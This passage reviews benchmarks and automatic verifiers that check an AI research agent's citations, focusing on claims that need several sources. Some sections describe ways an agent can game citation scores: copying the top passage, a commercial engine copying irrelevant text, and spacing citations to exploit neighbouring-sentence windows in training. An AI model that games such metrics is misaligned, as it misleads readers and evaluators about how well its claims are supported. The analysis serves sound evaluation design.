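Some evaluators instead split long documents into pieces, as do some of the verifiers Goo and colleagues tested. In *Cite Pretrain* (2025), a citation is correct if any one piece of up to 512 tokens entails the claim. Schuster and colleagues tested documents sentence by sentence and acknowledged that this doesn't directly support inferences from several sentences. This limitation had little effect because most sentences in their data were self-contained.

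They also tried a second step that joins the highest-scoring sentences and tests them together. This could put the two employment figures in one premise, but only if the first step selects both sentences. Neither sentence entails the fall on its own, so both may score too low to be selected.

The limit on the number of citations creates a similar problem for generalizations. A public implementation of an ALCE-style check, Hugging Face's *Citelab/citekit/evaluator/evaluator.py*, ignores every citation after the third by default. It would test "Factories in the region shed workers" against only the first three of the ten reports cited for it.

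### Copying the top passage

An agent can get an almost perfect citation score under ALCE by copying. Gao and colleagues tested two shortcuts on ASQA. One used the whole top search result as the answer and cited that result, and the other used only the result's first two sentences.

| Answer | Citation recall | Citation precision | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.6 | 72.5 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
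| Whole top passage | 99.4 | 99.4 | 35.1 | 20.8 |
| First two sentences | 98.7 | 98.7 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

Each copied response scored badly on at least one of ALCE's other two measures. Correctness on ASQA is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the response, and two sentences from one passage contained few of them. Fluency compares the response with human writing, and the whole passage scored badly because it was much longer than a typical human answer.

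These safeguards have gaps. A response that copied the whole passage scored within about five points of ChatGPT on correctness, so only its fluency score clearly set it apart, and Gao and colleagues use that score mainly as a sanity check because it is sensitive to length. They did not test a response that copies one useful sentence from each of several passages, which might do well on all the measures. Measuring correctness also requires a list of expected answers, which a developer rarely has for an open-ended research question.

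Choosing responses by their citation score also inflates that score. When Gao and colleagues sampled four ChatGPT responses per question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall, automatic recall rose by 8.6 points on ASQA, but recall as judged by human annotators rose by only 4.6 points.

Liu and colleagues found signs of copying in commercial search engines. Across the four they tested, citation precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) and the lowest usefulness rating (4.34 out of 5), and its sentences were the closest to the wording of their sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied irrelevant statements about biological evolution. Four systems with ratings between 4.34 and 4.62 are weak evidence of a general trade-off. Still, these precision scores come from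 a rule that credits partial support, so a fairer formula alone doesn't remove the advantage of copying, because a copied sentence is nearly always supported and a synthesis claim may not be.

### Judging citations against everything retrieved

A joint check also fails a sound claim if the agent leaves out one of the sources it needs. If the agent cites only Report A for the fall by a quarter, ALCE gives the claim a recall of 0, the same as for a fabrication. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) measured how often this happens in reasoning problems where people had named the premises behind each step. Of 230 claims that did not follow from their cited premises, 191 (83%) followed from the full set of premises in the problem. The share may be different for research reports.

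*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the judge all the retrieved passages, including those the response doesn't cite, along with the question and the full response. The judge, GPT-4o, first decides where each sentence comes from. If a sentence draws on the retrieved passages, the judge lists edits that would improve its citations and rates the citations from 1 to 5. A second method calculates a rating from the edits, and the final score combines the two ratings.

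If a claim cites only Report A, the judge can suggest adding Report B, so the developer knows what to fix. Under the guidelines, a sentence with a slightly unnecessary citation can still get a 4, so adding Report C would have little effect on the score.

CiteEval does not rate sentences that follow only from earlier sentences in the response, including calculations. About 9% of the sentences that annotators examined were of this type. An agent could cite Reports A and B for two employment figures and then write "Employment therefore fell by a quarter" without a citation or a penalty. But if it wrongly wrote "fell by half", the judge might still class the sentence as a calculation and leave it unrated.

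Xu and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of 1,000 responses. For individual sentences, CiteEval had a correlation of 0.731 with the human ratings, compared with 0.409 for ALCE's recall. Much of this improvement probably comes from a stronger judge, because another recall measure that uses GPT-4o reached 0.607 without CiteEval's edits. ALCE's precision matched the ratings poorly, with a correlation of 0.170 for whole responses, compared with 0.668 for CiteEval.

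CiteEval's advantage depends partly on detecting missing citations. When only sentences with citations counted, the sentence-level correlation fell to 0.469 for CiteEval and to 0.227 for ALCE's recall. The comparison also favors CiteEval because the human raters followed the same guidelines as its judge. Xu and colleagues do not report separate results for synthesis claims, so a high overall correlation could hide frequent errors on them.

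## Changing the unit that is checked: atomic facts and neighbouring sentences

ALCE and CiteEval both score whole sentences, but a sentence can contain several claims with different sources, and the citation for a claim may appear one sentence earlier. Some benchmarks therefore split sentences into atomic facts, the smallest pieces that a verifier can check separately. Others keep the sentence whole and also count citations from the surrounding text.

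### Splitting a sentence at its citations

*ALiiCE* (2024) presents a method for sentences with citations in the middle as well as at the end. In one of its examples, GPT-3.5 wrote that Victoria became queen of the United Kingdom on 20 June 1837, citing passage 3, while Anne became queen of England, Scotland and Ireland on 8 March 1702, citing passage 1. The method handles such a sentence in four steps:

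1. A parser builds a dependency tree, a diagram of which words in the sentence depend on which.
2. The method attaches each group of citation marks to the nearest word, preferably the one before it (here "1837" and "1702").
3. For each pair of groups, it finds the lowest point in the tree where their branches meet and separates the two branches, so that each group keeps only its own part of the sentence.
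4. A verifier tests each part against all the passages in its own group.

The claim about Victoria is then tested against passage 3 only, and the claim about Anne against passage 1 only.

This catches an error that ALCE misses. Suppose an agent writes "The plant employed 400 people in 2020, and its owner installed an automated line in 2022", but swaps the citations, putting Report D after the first half and Report A after the second. ALCE still gives full marks because the two reports together entail the sentence. *ALiiCE* gives zero because Report D has no employment figure and Report A doesn't mention the line.

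The method also avoids some false verdicts of redundancy. In another example, passage 3 supported both halves of a sentence and passage 4 supported only the second half. ALCE marked passage 4 as redundant because passage 3 supported the whole sentence on its own. Passage 4 counts as a good citation when it is tested against the second half alone. For GPT-3.5's answers with mid-sentence citations on ASQA, precision was 67.2 under ALCE and 74.2 under the new method. Recall fell from 80.4 to 75.4, probably because each part has fewer passages to support it. When annotators split the sentences by hand, precision was 75.2 and recall was 77.0.

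Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.71 between the method and the annotators for recall on ASQA and 0.62 for precision. The annotators knew the method and followed its definitions, so these figures show that the software applies its rules well but don't test whether the rules are right. Parsing garbled some claims, such as "Other radiological signs of fetal death include gas Deuel's halo sign", but cleaning them up changed the verifier's verdict in fewer than 1% of cases.

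However, the method rarely has anything to split. Depending on the model, only 7.5% to 30.2% of the answers on ASQA had mid-sentence citations. When all of a sentence's citations come at its end, the sentence stays whole and the check is the same as ALCE's.

### Splitting a sentence by its content

*WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits sentences wherever the citations are. Its dataset has about 7,000 summaries of Chinese web search results, with citations added by people. A small language model, trained on examples from ChatGPT, lists the sub-claims in each sentence. A sentence is supported if its cited documents entail either the whole sentence or every sub-claim, and no cited document contradicts the sentence. A citation is correct if its document entails the sentence or at least one sub-claim and doesn't contradict the sentence.

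To test this, Deng and colleagues had their evaluator predict which documents people had cited for each sentence. It found 73.4% of the human citations without splitting sentences and 82.3% with splitting, and 81.7% of its predictions were correct in both cases. Splitting therefore recovered citations that support only part of a sentence. The evaluator's agreement with the annotators on whether a sentence should cite a given document had a kappa of 0.65.

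The evaluator rejected about 13% of the sentences even when people had chosen the citations. Many of these rejections were probably wrong, since quality inspectors had reviewed every annotation.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, apply splitting to answers to questions about videos. Each citation gives the time span of the evidence and whether it is in the picture or the sound. A model first removes sentences that express reasoning instead of something a viewer can see or hear. It then splits the remaining cited sentences into atomic facts, and each fact keeps all the citations of its sentence. The verifier tests each fact against those citations together, then judges the citations one by one.

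On 80 answers to 20 questions, the automatic score had a correlation of 0.86 with scores based on human labels, compared with 0.58 for the best alternative, which used a judge model to rate each sentence directly. But the automatic score multiplies coverage, which is the share of checkable sentences that have any citation, by the quality of those citations. The correlation was 0.97 for coverage but only 0.65 for precision and 0.59 for recall, so the method detects whether a citation exists much better than whether it supports the fact.

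Inheriting citations also creates a new penalty. If the sentence about the plant's workforce and its automated line cites Reports A and D at the end, each of its two facts inherits both reports. Only two of the four resulting fact–citation pairs are supported, because Report A supports only the fact about the workforce and Report D only the one about the line. Precision is therefore 2/4, even though the sentence and its citations are correct.

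### What happens to "fell by a quarter"

Splitting solves the problem of two facts joined by "and", but not that of "fell by a quarter".

The table shows the citation precision of three correct sentences with their citations at the end, if the verifier makes no mistakes and Wan and colleagues' filter keeps all three. Each method accepts all three sentences as supported.

| Sentence | Cited reports | ALCE | Deng and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
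|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant employed 400 people in 2020, and its owner installed an automated line in 2022. | A, D | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| Employment fell by a quarter between 2020 and 2024. | A, B | 2/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 |
| Employment fell by a quarter, from 400 in 2020 to 300 in 2024. | A, B | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/6 |

In the second row, the rule from Deng and colleagues accepts the sentence but rejects both citations that support it, because the sentence has no smaller part that either report could entail. Including the two figures, as in the third row, gives each report a sub-claim to support, so the rule accepts both citations. An agent can easily write this way, and it helps readers see which numbers to look for.

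The last column depends on how one reads the method. Wan and colleagues describe precision as a measure of which citations are "strictly necessary", but their verifier judges each citation by itself. If precision counted necessary citations, the last two rows would be 2/2 and 4/6.

Splitting can also let unsupported conclusions through. Suppose an agent writes "The workforce fell from 400 to 300 because the owner installed an automated line" and cites Reports A, B and D. The splitter should list the cause as a separate sub-claim, which would then fail. If it lists only the two figures and the installation, all three pass, and so does the sentence, because Deng and colleagues' rule requires support only for the listed sub-claims. In their test of the splitter, the sub-claims together failed to entail the original sentence about 8% of the time. Some of those failures may be the verifier's mistakes,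 but the figure suggests that splitters do lose content.

Cutting at the citations has a similar weakness. Take "Employment fell from 400 in 2020 to 300 in 2024", with Report A cited after "2020" and Report B after "2024". Suppose the parser attaches both phrases to "fell". In the simplified version of *ALiiCE*'s algorithm, the first part keeps the verb and becomes "Employment fell from 400 in 2020", which Report A can't support because it has no later figure. In the detailed version, both parts lose the verb, so the verifier would receive the same fragments if the agent had written "rose".

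Checking the relation requires a record of which pieces of evidence are enough together. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) provide this in *WiCE*, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences and the web articles they cite. They split each sentence into sub-claims with GPT-3.5, the approach Deng and colleagues later adopted with ChatGPT. For each supported sub-claim, the dataset gives a minimal set of evidence sentences, so removing any one of them would leave the support incomplete.

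For "fell by a quarter", one minimal set would contain Report A's sentence giving the 400 and Report B's sentence giving the 300. Another would replace Report B's sentence with the one in Report C. Such labels can test whether a verifier recognizes joint support, which separate yes-or-no labels for each source can't do because the correct answer for every source is no.

### Borrowing citations from nearby sentences

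Writers often cite a source once and then discuss it for several sentences. A check that looks only at the citations in each sentence marks the later sentences as unsupported. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) allows for this practice in a benchmark where systems write the related-work section of a scientific paper from its abstract.

Their citation precision is similar to that of Deng and colleagues. A citation is precise if the source supports at least one claim in its sentence. Claim coverage is less strict than ALCE's recall. A sentence counts as covered if all its claims are supported by sources cited in that sentence or within *w* sentences before or after it. The main results use *w* = 1. The abstract that the system received also counts as a source for every sentence.

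Suppose the plant report contains these three sentences in order:

- "The plant employed 400 people in 2020" (cites Report A).
- "It employed 300 in 2024" (cites Report B).
- "Employment therefore fell by a quarter" (no citation).

With *w* = 1, the check can add only Report B to the last sentence's evidence, so the sentence fails. With *w* = 2, the check can add both reports, and the sentence passes. The sentence would also pass with *w* = 1 if the agent moved it between the other two, so the score depends on sentence order as well as evidence.

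All this assumes that the judge considers the borrowed sources together. The main description of the metric implies that it does, but the appendix refers to any one reference supporting the claim. Under that reading, "fell by a quarter" would fail no matter how wide the window is.

Patel and colleagues report that the judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human annotators on 80% of its support verdicts. They don't give separate figures for sentences that borrow citations or need several sources.

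A wide window risks letting uncited claims pass, and the published statistics suggest that even a narrow one does. A search agent based on Claude Opus 4 averaged 8 in-text citations and 27 sentences per report, yet its claim coverage was 76%. If each citation were in a different sentence, only 30% of the sentences would have one. With a window of one sentence on each side, eight well-spaced citations can reach 24 sentences, or 89%. Most of this agent's coverage seems to come from citations in neighbouring sentences or from the abstract. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over many reports.

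But a window doesn't guarantee a high score, because the sources still have to support the claims. An agent based on GPT-4.1 had 61 citations in 16 sentences but only 47% coverage. OpenAI's deep research agent had 6 citations in 74 sentences and 14% coverage.

When Patel and colleagues varied the window width *w* from 0 to 5, coverage rose with *w* for every system. They warn that readers find it harder to connect a claim with a distant citation. The incentive would be worse in training, because with *w* = 1 a policy could cite a source in only every third sentence without losing coverage, as long as the source also supports the sentences before and after. Reporting coverage for *w* = 0 as well would show whether a policy does this.

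### Tracing a claim back to an earlier citation

A window of neighbouring sentences gives a claim every citation in it, even unrelated ones. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for expert reports, instead has a model identify the earlier sentences that an uncited claim depends on. The claim is then assigned only the citations of those sentences.

In their example, a report says that multi-junction solar cells reached efficiencies above 45% in laboratories and cites a source. The next sentence attributes the increase to layers of different semiconductor materials, and a later paragraph says that the cells will reduce the land needed for solar farms. Neither claim has a citation, so both inherit the source from the first sentence. A further claim, that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, does not inherit the source because it does not depend on anything cited earlier.

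The verifier uses an inherited citation only to find the source to check. If that source contains the efficiency figure but nothing about land use, the claim about solar farms still fails.

Han and colleagues tested the tracing on 131 uncited claims, against links that experts had marked. About 71% of the citations it assigned were correct. With windows of up to 15 sentences, it found as many as 93% of the right citations, but also many more irrelevant ones. In the reports they evaluated, only 62.5% of the claims that needed outside evidence had their own citation. Tracing raised the share that the verifier could check to about 91%.

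Each irrelevant citation gives the verifier another chance to wrongly accept an unsupported claim. If it does so 5% of the time per source, and its errors are independent, at least one of ten borrowed sources would appear to support the claim 40% of the time.

The tests of the verifier provide more evidence on false rejections than on false acceptances. Two annotators checked 100 claims, reached a kappa of 0.80 and settled their disagreements by discussion. They labeled 82 claims as supported and only 5 as unsupported. In its final configuration, the verifier was 77.0% accurate, which matches 67 correct answers out of 87. At least 15 of its 20 errors must then be rejections of supported claims, a false rejection rate of at least 18%. On claims that Han and colleagues had falsified by negating them or changing their numbers, accuracy was 88.5%.

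Tracing could help with synthesis claims, because a sentence like "Employment therefore fell by a quarter" depends on two earlier sentences and can inherit the citations of both. The next step probably removes this benefit, because the system saves money by grouping claims that share a web page and checking up to 20 of them against that page at once. If it never shows the judge two pages together, the claim fails when checked against Report A alone and against Report B alone. The annotators' instructions also disadvantage such claims, since they required the cited document to contain the core facts "clearly and directly".

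The claim might also not be checked at all. Han and colleagues exempt statements derived from the report's own content, and Wan and colleagues filter out reasoning. Like CiteEval's exemption for calculations, either rule could leave both "fell by half" and "fell by a quarter" unchecked.

Deng and colleagues use a safer exemption, which excuses an uncited sentence only if the cited sentences in the rest of the summary entail it. The two sentences with the plant's employment figures entail "fell by a quarter" but not "fell by half", so the first claim is exempt and the second is checked and fails. This rule does test the relation against its premises, though the verifier has to get the arithmetic right and an agent gains nothing by including the correct conclusion. Oddly, if the agent cites Reports A and B for "fell by a quarter", the sentence is no longer exempt, and both citations count as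 wrong, as the table above shows.

### When models have to cite more finely

Changing the unit also changes what a model has to produce. Deng and colleagues gave three models the full text of the same web pages twice, the second time cut into passages half as long. The evidence was identical, but the models had to point to it more exactly. Citation F1, which combines precision and recall, fell for all three:

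| Model | F1, longer passages | F1, shorter passages | Supported by own citations, longer | Supported by own citations, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.2 | 51.3 | 72.2% | 65.2% |
| ChatGLM3-6B, fine-tuned | 51.9 | 42.9 | 65.8% | 56.3% |
| Baichuan2-7B, fine-tuned | 51.3 | 42.8 | 63.7% | 53.9% |

The models made up only slightly more, as the share of ChatGPT's sentences with support somewhere in the input fell from 88.9% to 86.5%. Most of the loss came from citing the wrong passages or too few of them. Shorter passages may also separate facts that used to be in one place, so a sentence that needed one citation now needs two. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may lose less.

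Wan and colleagues tested more recent models and compared two ways of getting citations. The model either cited evidence while writing its answer or added citations afterwards, sentence by sentence, where needed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the second method raised coverage from 78.3% to 97.0% on a set of questions that mainly require recognizing what happens in a video. Attribution, their F1 score for citation quality, rose slightly, from 64.9 to 67.1.

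On Video-MMMU, which requires more reasoning, coverage rose from 63.4% to 68.0%, but attribution fell from 67.3 to 43.7. On the same questions, attribution also fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 63.4 to 44.9) and Gemini 3 Flash (from 64.5 to 47.2). Wan and colleagues read the answers and found that the models had tied abstract reasoning steps to arbitrary moments in the video.

When Gemini 3 Flash built its answers from explicit steps, each checked against the evidence, its overall citation score on the recognition questions rose by an average of 9.6 points, but its share of correct answers fell by 7.4 points.

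## Verifiers built to reason across documents

A verifier that receives Reports A and B in the same input still has to recognize that together they entail "Employment at the plant fell by a quarter". It also has to reject the claim when either report is missing. Tests need to cover both abilities, because a verifier that accepts every claim would score perfectly on the first.

### Filling in missing premises

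Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, tested both on 1,625 statements that each need several pieces of evidence. The statements come from four existing datasets:

- **EntailmentBank** (340 statements) derives simple science statements step by step from basic facts, using 4.5 facts on average.
- **WiCE** (285) has Wikipedia sentences with 2.8 evidence sentences each.
- **HotpotQA** and **MuSiQue** (500 each) have questions that a reader can answer only by combining passages, here 3.4 on average. A model rewrote each question and its answer as a statement.

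The verifiers judged each statement against four sets of evidence. The complete set had everything needed to support the statement, and the redundant set added distracting material. The incomplete set lacked at least one required piece, and the uninformative set was a random selection that did not include all the required pieces. The correct answer was "entailed" for the complete and redundant sets and "not entailed" for the other two, so random guessing would score 50%.

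Cheng and colleagues tested two small entailment models and six general language models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on complete sets, then on incomplete sets.

| Verifier | EntailmentBank | WiCE | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI-xxlarge (entailment model) | 77 / 84 | 46 / 98 | 82 / 93 | 44 / 98 |
| NLI-xlarge (entailment model) | 87 / 79 | 55 / 96 | 82 / 90 | 48 / 95 |
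| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 / 19 | 87 / 28 | 83 / 55 | 40 / 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97 / 27 | 83 / 49 | 88 / 69 | 59 / 85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 97 / 20 | 87 / 61 | 81 / 71 | 36 / 90 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 / 17 | 83 / 67 | 87 / 65 | 48 / 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85 / 68 | 44 / 97 | 67 / 95 | 31 / 98 |
| GPT-4o | 97 / 34 | 68 / 85 | 82 / 75 | 48 / 84 |

On EntailmentBank, GPT-4o accepted nearly all the statements with complete evidence, but also about two-thirds of those with incomplete evidence. Given only the evidence that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet accepted the statement that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models fill gaps from their own knowledge, even though they were prompted to judge "based solely on a set of evidence".

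Some of these errors are debatable. The full derivation of the sunlight statement includes the fact that a hemisphere is a kind of place. If only that fact were missing, most readers would still accept the statement, and the standard from Rashkin and colleagues allows this kind of background knowledge. But in the example above, the evidence didn't mention summer or sunlight.

When a model checking citations fills gaps from memory, it hides missing citations. If an agent cites only Report A for the fall by a quarter, the model can't remember the missing 2024 figure for an invented plant, but it might remember the figure for a famous carmaker. The same citation error could then be missed in a report on the carmaker but caught in one on an obscure supplier. The results fit this explanation, since the language models rejected at least 84% of the incomplete sets on MuSiQue, where the facts are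 less familiar. Cheng and colleagues instead point to EntailmentBank's simpler language, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

MuSiQue shows the opposite problem. No verifier recognized more than 59% of the complete sets of evidence, although the evidence was usually only a few hundred tokens long. But some labels are questionable. One published example states that Honda, Toyota and Nissan opened US assembly plants in 1981, while the passage dates export restraints to 1981 and the plants to "a decade after the 1973 oil crisis". A careful verifier would reject the statement, and the benchmark would count this as an error. The low scores therefore reflect both missed inferences and bad labels.

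Distracting evidence lowered accuracy by at most about seven points, except for one entailment model that dropped from 44% to 27% on MuSiQue. Adding the off-topic Report D to A and B would therefore probably not stop most verifiers from recognizing the fall.

When the prompt told GPT-4o to check the evidence for relevance, completeness and redundancy, it got better at recognizing incomplete evidence but rejected complete evidence more often. Its accuracy rose from 34% to 63% on incomplete EntailmentBank sets, but fell from 97% to 88% on complete ones and from 68% to 50% on complete WiCE sets. Showing the language models an entailment model's verdict also made them stricter on both complete and incomplete sets.

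Another approach is to work out what evidence a claim needs before searching for it. Cheng and colleagues had models list premises that would prove a statement, then added those premises to the search query. With one search model, the top five results then contained 74% of the required evidence on MuSiQue, up from 65%, but 62% on WiCE, down from 64%. Splitting the statement into atomic facts didn't help on either dataset, probably because the pieces add no information to the query.

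This could help check the claim that employment "fell by a quarter" when the two reports are too long to check together. A model would list one premise about employment in 2020 and another about 2024, and a search could find the matching sentence in each report. The two-step method from Schuster and colleagues might miss both sentences.

### Training on claims that need several steps

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small verifiers to combine facts. They first measured how often this is necessary, using answers from six language models in the RAGTruth dataset. GPT-4o turned each source document into a graph in which every link connects two entities and describes their relation. It then picked out the links each claim relies on. A claim's hop count is the number of links in the largest connected group of those links.

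The claim "A Danish-owned plant employed 400 people in 2020" has two hops, one from the owner to the plant and one from the plant to its workforce. Among supported claims, 57% of those in summaries and in texts written from structured data had more than one hop, compared with 49% of those in answers to questions. The share was only 29% in the synthetic data used to train MiniCheck.

These figures don't show how many claims need an inference, because two facts joined by "and" can also count as two hops. The hops also lie within a single source document. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the graph handles some inferences badly. If a document states that a shop is open on Monday and on Tuesday, neither link matches the claim that it is open two days a week. The claim that employment "fell by a quarter" has the same problem, because the graph would contain the two employment figures but not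 the fall.

To create training data, Lei and colleagues reversed the procedure:

1. They built a graph from a document and selected a chain of three or four links.
2. A language model wrote a claim that covers the whole chain. The document and the claim form a supported example.
3. The model then removed one randomly chosen link from the document. The shortened document and the same claim form an unsupported example.

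This produced 1,034 examples of each type. Another 14,646 came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions. The unsupported examples made by removing a link train a verifier to detect missing premises, which the language models in Cheng and colleagues' test often missed. The labels come from the procedure rather than a model's judgment, but they are wrong whenever the model removing the link leaves any trace of it.

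The best version of FactCG averaged 77.2% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) across 11 datasets. A MiniCheck model of the same type and size reached 74.1%, and GPT-4o reached 75.9%. Without the new data, FactCG's score fell by about three points. Lei and colleagues tuned the cutoff for accepting a claim separately for each dataset, so a developer who uses a single cutoff may see lower scores.

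Another test measured whether the verifiers combined evidence. It used supported WiCE claims that need several sentences of evidence, and paired each document with a copy that had necessary sentences removed. A verifier gets credit only if it accepts the claim with the full document and rejects it with the shortened one.

| Verifier | Both answers correct | Accepted claims that it rejected after the removal |
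|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 24% | 34% |
| FactCG (RoBERTa) | 24% | 54% |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa) | 27% | 38% |
| FactCG (DeBERTa) | 34% | 45% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 29% | 37% |
| FactCG (Flan-T5) | 32% | 46% |

The best verifier got both answers right for only a third of the claims. FactCG still accepted roughly half of the claims it had originally accepted after the necessary evidence was removed. The annotators may have missed other support in some documents, but this is unlikely to explain so many cases.

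The last column can also mislead. The two RoBERTa models got the same share of pairs right, but the figures imply that FactCG accepted only about 45% of the claims with full documents, compared with 71% for MiniCheck. FactCG therefore scored better in the last column because it accepted fewer claims. The DeBERTa version of FactCG is more convincing, because it accepted slightly more supported claims than MiniCheck and still got more pairs right.

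FactCG can't combine facts from distant parts of a long source, because it splits the source into pieces of 400 or 550 tokens, depending on the version, scores each piece separately, and keeps the highest score.

### Searching beyond the cited sources

DeepFact-Eval, which Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, developed for research reports, looks for its own evidence. It works in a loop:

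1. It reads the whole report to find the context of a claim.
2. It plans several search queries, retrieves documents and summarizes them.
3. It asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details that the summary left out.
4. It either searches again or gives a verdict with reasons.

If an agent cited only Report A for the claim of a fall by a quarter, DeepFact-Eval could find Report B and accept the claim. For "automation probably caused the fall", it might find that the plant lost a big customer in 2023, which none of the four reports mentions. But DeepFact-Eval checks claims against the available literature, so it would also pass a correct claim with a wrong link. Huang and colleagues chose this test because citation checks miss uncited claims, which often combine several documents, and because a cited source may be outdated or disputed.

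Huang and colleagues tested DeepFact-Eval on 621 claims from 15 reports, including 120 claims they had deliberately falsified, for example by reversing cause and effect or merging separate facts into a misleading statement. DeepFact-Eval was 83.4% accurate with GPT-4.1 as its underlying model and 87.2% accurate with GPT-5. The table compares the GPT-4.1 version with two other verifiers that use the same model. SAFE checks atomic facts against search snippets, and GPT-Researcher is a research agent that Huang and colleagues used as a verifier. The false acceptance rates are estimates from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

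| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims it rejected | Unsupported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 20% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | about 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | about 24% |

SAFE often rejected claims because no single snippet supported them. GPT-Researcher made the opposite error, accepting claims when it found material on the same topic. DeepFact-Eval used follow-up questions to reduce false rejections without accepting nearly every claim, but it still accepted about a quarter of the unsupported ones.

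Specialists working alone were right on only 60.8% of hidden claims with known answers, so Huang and colleagues had them review the verdicts and reasons of automatic verifiers over three rounds. This raised their accuracy to 90.9%. DeepFact-Eval supplied the verdicts in two of the rounds, so the labels may have shifted towards its judgments, which would favor it. Huang and colleagues recognize this risk and plan for experts to recheck the labels after larger updates. They don't report separate results for synthesis claims.

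### Three definitions of support

General language models can check a claim against several sources together without special training, but the result depends on how the prompt defines support. Three published prompts would give very different results for the plant claims.

*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares citations of different lengths using the judge prompt from LongBench-Cite, a benchmark for cited answers about long documents. The judge receives all the cited text together and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The prompt's definition of full support first requires only that most of the statement's information come from the text, but then limits the grade to cases where the statement and parts of the text are "almost identical".

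Neither report contains a sentence almost identical to "Employment fell by a quarter". A judge that follows the restriction can therefore give the claim 0.5 at most, even though the judge has both figures. Precision would still be perfect, because a separate prompt requires only that each citation support some key points. The combined F1 score would be at most 0.67, compared with 1 for a restatement. A judge that follows the more generous part of the definition could give both the claim and the restatement 1, so the score also depends on which part the judge follows.

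In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote a more lenient prompt for CATS, their framework for scoring answers that draw on conflicting documents. The judge first lists every document that supports the claim by itself. If there are none, it checks whether two documents together establish the claim. Reports A and B pass at this second step.

The scoring formula then gives credit if the answer cites either document of the pair. An agent could cite only Report A and still get full marks, as long as Report B was among the retrieved documents. This avoids penalizing a sound claim for a missing citation, but a reader can't check the claim from that citation alone.

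The two-document limit excludes claims that need more sources, such as "At least three factories in the region shed workers" when each report covers only one factory. But another rule counts a specific instance as support for a general claim, so "Factories in the region shed workers" could pass with a report about one factory. Judges must also "bias toward inclusion when in doubt", and Mishra and colleagues describe the resulting score as an upper bound on strict grounding.

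The *CompareDR* prompt lets the verifier combine evidence but not infer missing premises. It requires two verdicts. The citation verdict uses only the pages that the report cites for the claim. The fact verdict can also use pages that the verifier finds by searching, but these pages can't "repair the original-citation judgment". If an agent cites only Report A for the fall, the citation verdict stays "partial", but the fact verdict can be "supported" once the verifier finds Report B. The two verdicts help a developer tell a missing citation from a fabricated claim.

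The table shows the results if the judges follow each prompt literally and all four reports are among the retrieved documents. For the general claim in the last row, the retrieved documents also include ten reports on individual factories.

| Claim | Cited reports | LongBench-Cite | CATS | CompareDR, citation verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed 300 in 2024 | B | Full | Credit | Supported |
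| Fell by a quarter | A, B | At most partial | Credit | Supported |
| Fell by a quarter | A | At most partial | Credit | Partial |
| Automation probably caused the fall | A, B, D | At most partial | No credit, as it needs three reports | Partial |
| Factories in the region shed workers | Ten factories, one report each | At most partial | Credit | Supported only if the ten reports cover enough of the region |

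CompareDR's definition suits synthesis claims best, but the rule on missing premises needs interpretation. Neither Report A nor Report B states that 300 is three-quarters of 400, or that both figures count the same workforce. A judge has to do the arithmetic. Assuming that the workforce is the same is riskier, and a cautious judge could reject the claim because of it. The prompt would be clearer if it allowed arithmetic and unit conversion but not new facts about the plant.

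It is also uncertain how well judges follow the rule. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested filled gaps even though their prompt limited them to the evidence. CompareDR's wording is more explicit and its judge is newer, but its published results don't include a test with a premise removed. A review of its verdicts found other mistakes, such as lowering a score because a source was inaccessible, which the prompt forbids. The scoring judge's overall agreement with human preferences was 69 of 80 pairs of reports, with or without the verification results. That measure covers the quality of whole reports, so it is weak evidence about individual citations.

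### What joint checks cost

Searching and reading several documents is expensive. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval used about 517,000 input tokens and cost $1.16 per claim. A report with 100 claims would cost $116 to check. A training question with eight such reports would cost $928 to check, before any savings from checking similar claims together.

CompareDR uses far less compute because it checks only claims that could change its assessment. Its records contain about 16,000 verification responses for 360 reports, or roughly 44 responses and 300,000 tokens per report. It would skip an agent's synthesis claims whenever the judge didn't rate them important enough.

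Huang and colleagues cut the cost of DeepFact-Eval to $0.21 per claim by checking related claims in groups of ten, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%. Nearly all of this loss, which they describe as minor, came from accepting more unsupported claims. DeepFact-Eval accepted about 44% of unsupported claims, up from about 24%, and still rejected about 11% of supported ones.

Verifiers that recognize joint support more often can also accept more claims whose evidence is incomplete. Averaged over Cheng and colleagues' four datasets, Llama 3.1 70B recognized 82% of the complete sets, the most of any verifier, but accepted 43% of the incomplete ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 10% of the incomplete sets but recognized 57% of the complete ones. NLI-xlarge, a much smaller entailment model, also accepted 10% of the incomplete sets and recognized 68% of the complete ones. A developer could use such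 a model as an inexpensive second check on short passages, but it would still reject about a third of the claims that the evidence jointly supports.

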